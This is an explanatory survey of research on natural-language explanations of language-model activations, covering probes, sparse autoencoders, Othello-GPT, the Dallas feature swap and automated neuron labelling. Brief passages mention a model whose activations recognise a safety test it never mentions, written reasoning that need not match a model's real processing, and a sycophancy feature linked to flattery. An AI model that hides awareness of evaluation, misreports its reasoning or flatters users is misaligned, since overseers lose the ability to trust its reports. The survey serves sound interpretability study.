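# Natural-language explanations of neural network internals and their relation to external concepts

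## Internal states, concepts and explanations in words

A neural network is a program that turns its input into numbers and transforms those numbers in a series of steps to produce an output. People design the training procedure, which then determines what each step does. Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned and why they behave as they do. One branch tries to explain this in ordinary language, using methods that take numbers from the middle of a network and return a sentence such as "the customer is annoyed but polite".

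Such a sentence is hard to check, even though it is easy to read, because no dictionary pairs a network's numbers with their meanings. Researchers also disagree about what it would mean for the sentence to be right.

### One sentence through a language model

Suppose a language model has to continue the text "Mara's flight leaves at six, so she set the alarm for". A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here it might produce thirteen, counting the comma. For each token, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers called the token's embedding. Such a list is also a vector, a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The lists have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

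The thirteen vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream: a channel that every layer reads from and adds to. What one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule for layer $\ell$ is

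$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update alone.

The last token, "for", starts with the same vector it would have in a recipe or a contract. Attention in successive layers then adds information from "alarm", "six" and "flight". By layer 20 of, say, 32, the vector may encode a journey, an early hour and the need for a clock time as the next word. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or internal state. This short text has 13 tokens, so it produces 13 × 32 = 416 activations.

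After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "for" by a table of weights, called the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores to probabilities. If "four" is the most probable token, the model appends it to the text and repeats the process. Elhage and colleagues note that, despite its name, the unembedding need not undo the embedding. The embedding represents the current token, while the unembedding is used to predict the next one.

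### From neurons to features

If the activation at "for" does contain something about an early morning, there is little reason to think that a single number in the residual stream represents it. An engineer could rotate the axes of the whole space, adjust every weight table that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but quite different individual numbers.

The guess is more reasonable inside an MLP, because a simple function acts on each number separately. These numbers are called neurons, and a few of them match a single concept, though this is rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

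The leading account of why this happens is superposition, set out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each of very many concepts its own direction, with some interference between them, which is low when few of the concepts occur at the same time. Each neuron then lies partly along many directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. They consider one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network can predict that token with certainty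 but must divide its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

For these reasons researchers mostly look for features: directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept each. "Concept" has a wide sense here. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, it means a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. "Feature" is less settled. Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions (any function of the input, any property of the input that people understand, and any property to which a large enough network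 would reliably devote a neuron) and leaned towards the neuron definition without insisting on it. Barez and colleagues add a causal demand: activity along the feature should predict the concept, and changing it should change behaviour that has to do with the concept. If features are directions, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with $\phi_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on this input. At "for", the features for air travel and for clock times might have large weights and the one for Korean text a weight of zero. Some concepts seem to need curved or otherwise more complicated structures, so the sum is a useful approximation and not a law.

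Three tools recur in work on features. The first is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from activations. To build a probe for whether a text concerns travel, a researcher labels activations from texts that do and texts that do not, then fits a formula that separates the two groups. A good score shows that the property is decodable, meaning that it can be extracted from the activations, but does not show that the model uses this information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

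A probe needs someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, usually with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$, and training minimises

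$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand. A person or another language model has to label the features afterwards, typically by looking at the texts on which each one is most active.

In steering, a researcher adds a vector $v$, scaled by some strength, to the activation at one layer while the model runs, and observes how the output changes. Researchers often compute $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, such as evening flights from morning flights. If adding $-v$ at the word "for" makes the model write "four in the afternoon", the direction causally influences the answer. This result doesn't establish the mechanism, because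 the added vector may disturb several features at once.

### What an explanation can be about

An explanation of the activation at "for" might read, "The text mentions a flight at six and an alarm." This describes the input, so anyone with the text could write it or check it. Another explanation might read, "The flight is in the morning." The text doesn't specify this, since six could be six in the evening. The explanation is a claim about what the state represents, and it can be true of the state even if Mara is flying in the evening. A third might read, "This state makes the model name an hour before six." This is a claim about how the state affects later behaviour, and testing it requires changing the state.

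The three descriptions can differ even for a single feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that pushes the output towards the concept of war. A label based on only the input or only the output would leave out one of these, while the two together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Much confusion about whether an explanation is correct comes from testing it as one kind of description when it is worded as another.

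All of these differ from a model's own account of itself. Suppose a user asks "Why four?" and the model replies that Mara needs two hours to get to the airport. The reply is part of the transcript, the visible text of a model's input and output. The model produced the reply by predicting tokens, as it did "four", and the reply may or may not match the processing that led to "four". The same holds for the reasoning steps that many models write before an answer. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training teaches a model to write such steps on the way to an answer, but the answer need not depend on them.

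An activation reader is any method that turns an activation of a neural network, called the target model, into text. It is meant to reveal information that the transcript leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, uses a safety test as its motivating example, in which the activations may represent the scenario as artificial even though the model's written output never mentions testing.

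Text generated from an activation can still be false. Many activation readers are language models, and their own training can influence what they write. Given the activation at "for", one of them might write "a morning flight from Lisbon". If nothing in the activation concerns Lisbon, that detail is a confabulation, a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the activation. An explanation is faithful when its claims are true of the target model's state or processing.

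### Five standards

Nearly everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but nobody can measure faithfulness directly, so researchers judge explanations by five other standards. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another.

By one standard, an internal state stands for a situation in the world, somewhat as the position of a gauge's needle stands for the pressure in a boiler, and an explanation is right when it names that situation. For the activation at "for", a candidate explanation is "someone must get up early to travel". If this explanation is right, the state should occur when a text describes such a situation in quite different words, and it should be absent when a text uses the same words about something else.

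Under a narrower standard, an explanation only has to predict activity, usually that of one neuron or feature. It is right if a person who knows nothing else can use it to tell on which texts, and at which words, the neuron or feature will be active. This is easier to score than the match with a situation, but it is also less strict. "Times before eight o'clock" may predict a feature's activity almost as well as "having to get up early", because the two tend to occur together.

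Others want to ask questions about an activation, such as "Is the flight in the morning?" or "Is Mara travelling alone?", and count the correct answers instead of seeking a single best description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations placed in their prompts. To score the answers, somebody has to know independently what the activation contains.

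An explanation of an activation can be tested without an answer key. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and the result is compared with the original. If the two match closely, the explanation must have carried most of the activation's information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses this principle. The explanation "a flight at six, an alarm, a clock time comes next" might score well on this test without showing why the model wrote "four" rather than "five".

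The remaining standard concerns the person who reads the explanation. An engineer repairing a travel assistant needs to know at which layer the assumption of a morning flight arose. Mara needs to know whether the assistant has made that assumption, so that she can correct it. Both explanations can be true, but neither would serve the other reader. A tailored explanation is one whose content or wording depends on who will read it and why. This idea resembles the pragmatist view in philosophy that what counts as an explanation depends on the interests of the person asking. Šekrst and Geld mention that view and reply that one can still ask whether the explanation is true of the state, whatever the person's interests.

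### Three disputed questions

People who hold these standards disagree about whether turning a state into words and turning words into a state are inverse operations. If they were, a round trip in either direction would end where it began. The description "Early flight, alarm not yet set" fits the activation at "for", but it also fits activations from many other texts, and several other sentences would fit this activation equally well. Processing a description of a state also does not put a model in that state, just as reading the word "seasick" does not make a person seasick. People disagree about how much a trained pair of models can overcome these problems, and whether success would show that the words are true.

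Another question is what an explanation adds to the transcript. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, borrow the term "privileged information" from philosophy, where it refers to knowledge of an agent's state that others cannot observe directly. For a network, it means information about the target model that nobody could get from its transcript alone. An activation reader can seem to supply such information when it does not. For example, it may recover the words "flight", "six" and "alarm" from the activation and then infer that the flight is in the morning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. The answer is correct, but the reader inferred it from the text, and the target model may not have represented the time of day at all.

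The last dispute is over whether English has words, or at least manageable descriptions, for what the target model represents. Every activation reader that writes English depends on this. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition of "feature" that allows for features people can't yet describe, and they imagined a protein-folding model that relies on a chemical structure no chemist has yet understood. On a smaller scale, the model's activations on the alarm sentence could represent something just as unfamiliar, such as a quantity that combines the lateness of the hour, the formality of the prose and the likely length of the next word. That mixture might be useful for prediction in thousands of texts. An activation reader limited to everyday English would have to describe it at length, substitute the nearest familiar word, or leave it out.

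## The view that internal states stand for situations in the world

People who think that activations stand for situations in the world claim that activations vary with something outside the network, that later layers act on them, and that they can be wrong. Similarly, the needle of a boiler's pressure gauge moves with the pressure, and the operator opens a valve when it climbs too high. If the needle sticks, she opens the valve at the wrong time. If this view of activations is correct, an explanation can be right or wrong about what an activation stands for, regardless of who reads it or what method produced it.

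### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these claims into tests for language models. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She took these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. Nicholas Shea, for instance, explains representation in terms of internal states that serve a task by standing in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and by interacting in internal processes. Harding offers her conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

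In her example, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" in a grammar test, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it makes sense only if some state in BERT can stand for a part of speech, and can stand for the wrong one.

To test for information, Harding uses probes. The information that an activation $h$ carries about a property $Z$ is

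$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can't fall below $H(Z\mid h)$, so a successful probe guarantees a certain amount of information. A failed probe guarantees nothing, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, the researcher edits the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about that property, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. Keeping other properties unchanged is hard, and Harding shows why it matters with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". An edit meant to erase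 the number of the nouns might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence, and BERT would then fail because of that disruption rather than because it lost the number information.

To study errors, the researcher edits in the opposite direction, taking an input on which the model fails and moving the activation until the probes read the true value, then checks whether the output improves. With "waltzes", that would mean moving the activation from "verb" towards "noun" and checking whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

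Not all philosophers require that a representation be capable of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so they needn't appear in a test for whether a state represents. The possibility of error still matters for reading explanations, because without it "The flight is in the morning" could never be a true account of a mistaken state.

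### Propositions and beliefs

People usually want to know much more about a model than which properties it represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents *Kill humans* and in one that represents *Don't kill humans*. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that models an earthquake as having happened differs greatly from one that has an earthquake as its goal. Propositional interpretability, as he calls it, therefore aims at propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire or degree of confidence directed at a proposition.

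His practical aim is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In his toy example, a chess program's log would record the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. The project has a precedent in the 1970s, when David Lewis asked how one could work out the beliefs and desires of a person called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person.

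Chalmers finds that existing tools fall short of such a log. A sparse autoencoder produces an open-ended list, but mostly of concepts rather than whole propositions, and some of its features may not even represent concepts. A feature for sycophancy, for example, could be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery. A probe can test for a whole proposition, but only if someone already knows when that proposition is true. The closest to a solution among the methods he discusses is from Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names in an activation, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name the model has bound to which country. Together, the probes can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every such sentence, but the method works only within a small, regimented set of facts.

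Chalmers responds to the objection that networks have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires, by defining a looser class of attitudes that doesn't require a mind. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without settling whether it thinks.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are stricter about one attitude, belief. They look for an internal state that tags sentences as true or false, and ask how far it meets four requirements. The tags should be mostly accurate on questions where the model can be expected to have accurate information. They should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite tags and a paraphrase gets the same one. They should be uniform, so that the same decoding works for sentences about cities, numbers and plants. Finally, the model should use the tags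 to produce its output.

The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein review shows that accuracy alone proves little. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that seemed to read truth from activations. Their data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Uniformity also looks doubtful, because Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets all four requirements, and they think that talking about a model's beliefs would then be of little use.

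They do reject one popular argument for that conclusion, namely that a language model can't track truth because it only predicts the next token. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce.

### A board inside a network

The best test case so far is the board game Othello, because the researcher knows exactly what situation the states should stand for. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. A list of moves doesn't include the colour of each disc, so one has to work it out by following the flips.

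Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a string of tokens for squares, and nothing in the training described a board, colours or rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the total, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

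They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one extra layer of computation got as few as 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network always got about 25% or more wrong.

To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads, the researchers changed the activations, from a middle layer to the last, until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Stored patterns of play can't easily explain this result, since no game in the training data led to such a board.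 The edit also shows how an internal state can be in error, because the edited state misrepresents the actual game and the network predicts moves that fit the altered board.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that because the successful probes were nonlinear, the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe, which can do little more than take weighted sums, reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels. The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty"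 direction left 0.02. Without an edit, there were about 2.7 errors per case in both tests.

The network keeps track of the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. "There is a black disc on E4" was therefore a slightly wrong translation of its internal state, although it was right that the state is about what is on E4.

Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game. All reached up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models. In chess, according to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), linear probes also recover the pieces, and edits shift the predicted moves as expected. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of the probes' success requires knowledge of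 flips, since a probe might do well just by knowing which squares are occupied, who played there and how long ago. The study measures how accurately the board can be predicted by assuming that discs never change colour, and counts only the network's improvement over that baseline. The claim of an internal board still holds under this stricter test, most strongly when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

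*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it. This account is too simple for the second half of the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues increasingly often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. A shortcut may be enough near the end, when most empty squares are legal anyway. Yet edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors per case. The network therefore seems to use both the board and the shortcut, so reading only the board would describe the state correctly but not fully explain the move.

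Most of these edits also changed several layers at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network builds and uses its model at the same time, so one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it.

In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, with qualifications, that they understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits to the network's internal state establish a learned representation with a demonstrated role in prediction, but denies that calling this representation a world model shows that the network understands. That seems right, and explanations in words don't need the claim about understanding. If an activation reader wrote "the player to move holds E4", it would be correct if the state represents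 this and the network uses that representation.

### Places, towers and Dallas

Language is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the situations a text might describe. Geography and history are exceptions, since places have coordinates and events have dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear probes to language models' activations on the names of places and historical figures. *Emergent World Beliefs* summarises their result as cities and countries falling into a coherent coordinate system, and historical figures lining up along an axis of time. The models had learned this structure from ordinary text.

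This is good evidence that the activations contain geographic information, but by itself it is no evidence that the model uses it. Neighbouring towns occur in similar texts, so a map could form in the activations as a side effect of learning which words go together, even if no later layer uses it. To test for use, researchers could shift one city's coordinates north in the activations and check whether the model's answers about the city's climate or its distance to Canada change.

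The same gap affects a great deal of older research. Between about 2015 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the activations of language models, and catalogued what they found. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model under study. The best response is to combine a probe with an edit, as in the Othello work. An edit alone isn't enough either. Chalmers discusses a method that locates the part of a model that matters for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and then alters it so that the model says "Rome". The altered model may recommend flying to Rome to see the tower, but given "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. Its behaviour fits a new belief when the prompt starts from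 the tower but not when it starts from Rome, which is evidence against a single state standing for the tower's location.

The Dallas experiment provides better evidence because it examines an internal state that precedes the answer and then changes it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question never mentions Texas. According to Šekrst and Geld's account of the study, a graph of which features contributed to which others showed that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The content of the internal state predicted which new answer the model would give.

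However, the feature for Texas, like the others in the graph, belongs to a second network that the researchers trained to imitate parts of the original in a more readable form. Šekrst and Geld regard this problem as reduced but not removed. The original model produced the answer "Sacramento", and an inaccurate substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the substitute could still match the original's outputs even if its readable parts corresponded to nothing inside the original.

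Even if the feature is genuine, the swap doesn't show which proposition it belongs to. It could be part of "Dallas is in Texas", or only of "the answer has to do with Texas". Making the same swap under questions about the state's governor, neighbours or coast would provide more evidence. The wider the range of answers that changed together, the stronger the case that the internal state stands for where Dallas is.

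### Translating Neuralese

In all these cases, the researcher guesses what a state stands for and then tests the guess. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a way to choose a description by calculation instead. They studied messages between two networks rather than the inside of one, and called the language of those messages "neuralese".

In one of their games, two cars have to cross a junction without colliding, and neither can see the other. At each step, each car's network observes its own position, receives a message of 64 numbers from the other, chooses an action and sends a message of its own. Training rewards success but doesn't specify what the numbers mean. They might give exact coordinates, or they might only indicate that the car is entering the junction. People played the same game with typed messages. French-English translation can be learned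 from paired sentences, but the researchers had no network messages paired with English equivalents, so they needed another definition of a good translation. They defined two messages as having the same meaning if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

The method starts from how often a speaker in each situation $s$ sends a message $z$, written $p(z\mid s)$. For the networks this comes from a model of their behaviour, and for people from a small network fitted to the records of their games. Bayes' rule then gives what a listener who already observes $c$ should believe about $s$ after hearing $z$:

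$$\beta_z(s\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid s)\,p(s,c)}{\sum_{s'}p(z\mid s')\,p(s',c)}.$$

The next step compares the beliefs that follow from the vector $z$ with those that follow from a candidate phrase $z'$:

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_s \beta_z(s\mid c)\,\log\frac{\beta_z(s\mid c)}{\beta_{z'}(s\mid c)}\Big].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the beliefs are identical. The average gives most weight to contexts in which speakers are likely to use the two messages. The translation of the vector is the phrase with the lowest $q$. Because the sums run over every possible situation, the program estimates them from a sample.

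Suppose a car is equally likely to be approaching the junction, in it or past it, and the listener can see nothing useful. Then $q$ is the divergence between two rows of beliefs.

| Message | How often a speaker sends it when approaching / in / past | Listener's belief: approaching / in / past | Divergence from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vector | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 0 |
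| "ok" | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.46 |
| "crossing now" | 0.02 / 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.004 |

For "ok", the calculation is 0.1 ln(0.10/0.33) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.33) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.33), or about 0.46. The method picks "crossing now". People say "ok" all the time, so it tells the listener nothing, but a conventional translation program would still pick it because it looks for the phrase people use most often in the situations where the vector occurs. "Ok" has a probability of 0.50 in those situations, against about 0.17 for "crossing now".

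Andreas and colleagues considered another definition, on which two messages mean the same if they make the listener do the same thing. They use an example with three shapes to show that this definition can give a different translation from one based on the listener's beliefs. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The few-sided shape and the hexagon are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. A translator who matches beliefs translates "hexagon" as "many", which is true but doesn't tell the listener which lever to pull, because the two many-sided shapes differ in size. A translator who matches behaviour translates it as "few", so the listener pulls the right lever but falsely believes that the shape has few sides.

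They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the system as well as cooperate with it. The same choice seems right for reading activations. If a sentence leads an engineer to the correct repair by giving her a false belief about the model, that belief will mislead her the next time.

Matching beliefs also partly preserves behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener always chooses the best action given the message, and $q$ is at most $D$, then translation lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. For "crossing now", this bound is about 0.09. For "hexagon" and "many", $D$ is ln 2 and the bound is 1.18, which is uninformative because rewards cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only where the other language has a phrase that fits closely.

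Translating by matching beliefs beat both random translation and the conventional method in two games in which players had to identify a colour or a picture of a bird. In the harder driving game, a listener had to tell from a translated message which of two situations the speaker was in, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simulated human listener was right 57% of the time with vectors translated into English, and a network was right 61% of the time with English translated into vectors. When speaker and listener shared a language, accuracy was 77% for English and 85% for vectors. Networks that drove alongside replays of human players earned an average reward of 1.54 with translations chosen by belief and 1.49 with the conventional method, compared with 1.93 when two networks drove together. These gains are modest, and the figures for English are approximate because the simulated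 listener agreed with real people on only 77% of driving cases.

Andreas and colleagues suggested treating any network with an encoder and a decoder as a speaker and a listener. For an activation, the later layers would be the listener. But the calculation requires a list of the possible situations and their probabilities, which nobody could write out for the activation at "for" in the sentence about Mara's flight. The method also selects explanations from a fixed set of phrases. The definition still applies to activations, so an explanation is right to the extent that it gives its reader the beliefs about the situation that the activation would justify.

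### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Everything so far supports the view that networks often represent parts of a situation, but two studies suggest that these parts often don't fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. The transformers almost always proposed turns that the streets allow. A model with a coherent map should also accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination, and it should distinguish routes that lead to different junctions. The transformers did poorly on these tests. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist, and the transformers often failed when forced to take a detour.

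In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on each planet. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The transformer had apparently learned to continue orbits without using a general notion of force.

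Internal states in these networks may still stand for something. A street map with errors is still a map, and Harding's condition about error requires that a representation can be wrong. The 2024 tests also measure only outputs, so a network could in principle have a correct state at one layer that later layers use incorrectly. Coherence also appears to depend on the training data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested two Othello networks and found the one trained on random legal games coherent, but not the one trained on human tournament games. Li and colleagues had earlier found a difference in the same direction. Their tournament network made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games.

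These replies preserve the claim that states represent, but they create a problem for anyone who wants to explain those states in words. From "The car is at the corner of Broadway and 42nd Street", a reader may infer everything that follows from being there, such as which streets are adjacent and how to get around a closed one. The network's state may support only some of these inferences, and Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement is a way to check how many. An explanation that passes a test on one question, as in the Dallas case, could still mislead readers about another question.

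### Words or the world

A different objection accepts that the internal states have structure but disputes what that structure represents. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed, and don't directly represent the world. On this view, the state for Texas stands for a way in which suitable texts continue, and only the reader connects it with a place.

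Chalmers calls the question tricky because language models were first trained to predict words. He thinks that they can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that they arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use. The Othello results fit the claim about structure. Othello-GPT was trained only on strings of tokens, but its internal states and the effects of editing them make sense if the states represent a board. However, the same states could equally well be interpreted as representing any other game with the same structure, even one played without discs.

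The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. He imagined a planet where the seas are filled with a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. People there with the same internal states as ours would use the word "water" for that liquid. If the same holds for neural networks, no method that reads only activations can determine everything those activations are about. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment when they are available, and otherwise using descriptions that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

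Descriptions are enough for most explanations. Mara doesn't exist, so the activation at "for" can't stand for her flight. But it can stand for a kind of situation in which somebody has to be up early to travel, and a sentence describing that kind of situation can be true or false of the activation.

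## The view that an explanation should predict when a part of the network is active

A neuron or feature has a single activation value at each token, so even a short label predicts that the value will be high where the text fits the label and close to zero elsewhere. On this view, a label is right to the extent that this prediction is accurate. Researchers don't have to settle whether the neuron stands for something in the world, and a program can check the predictions, so they can label far more neurons than people could by hand.

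### From image networks to GPT-2

The idea comes from research on image recognition. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compared the regions of images where a neuron was active with regions that people had marked as showing an object or texture. It labelled each neuron with the concept that overlapped most, so it could only choose from concepts that people had already marked. MILAN, published by Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, wrote free-form descriptions instead. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, it looked for the description with the most mutual information with the active regions, which favours specific phrases over ones that fit almost any image. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that labels from such methods poorly predicted neurons' activity on new images.

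Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, made prediction the test of a label. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 on which the neuron was most active. GPT-4 received these texts with the activation at each token and wrote a short label. A separate run of GPT-4, called the simulator, then received the label and some texts without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The label's score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$ over all tokens:

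$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron is active on words about having to get up early. Here are its activations on two short texts, along with what a simulator might predict from two candidate labels.

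| | Wake | me | at | five | Lunch | is | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "having to get up early" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2, and their squared differences from that average add up to 88. The predictions from "times of day" average 2.5, and their squared differences add up to 150. The products of the two differences at each token add up to 60, so the score is 60/√(88 × 150), or about 0.52. For "having to get up early", the score is 96/√(88 × 123.5), or about 0.92.

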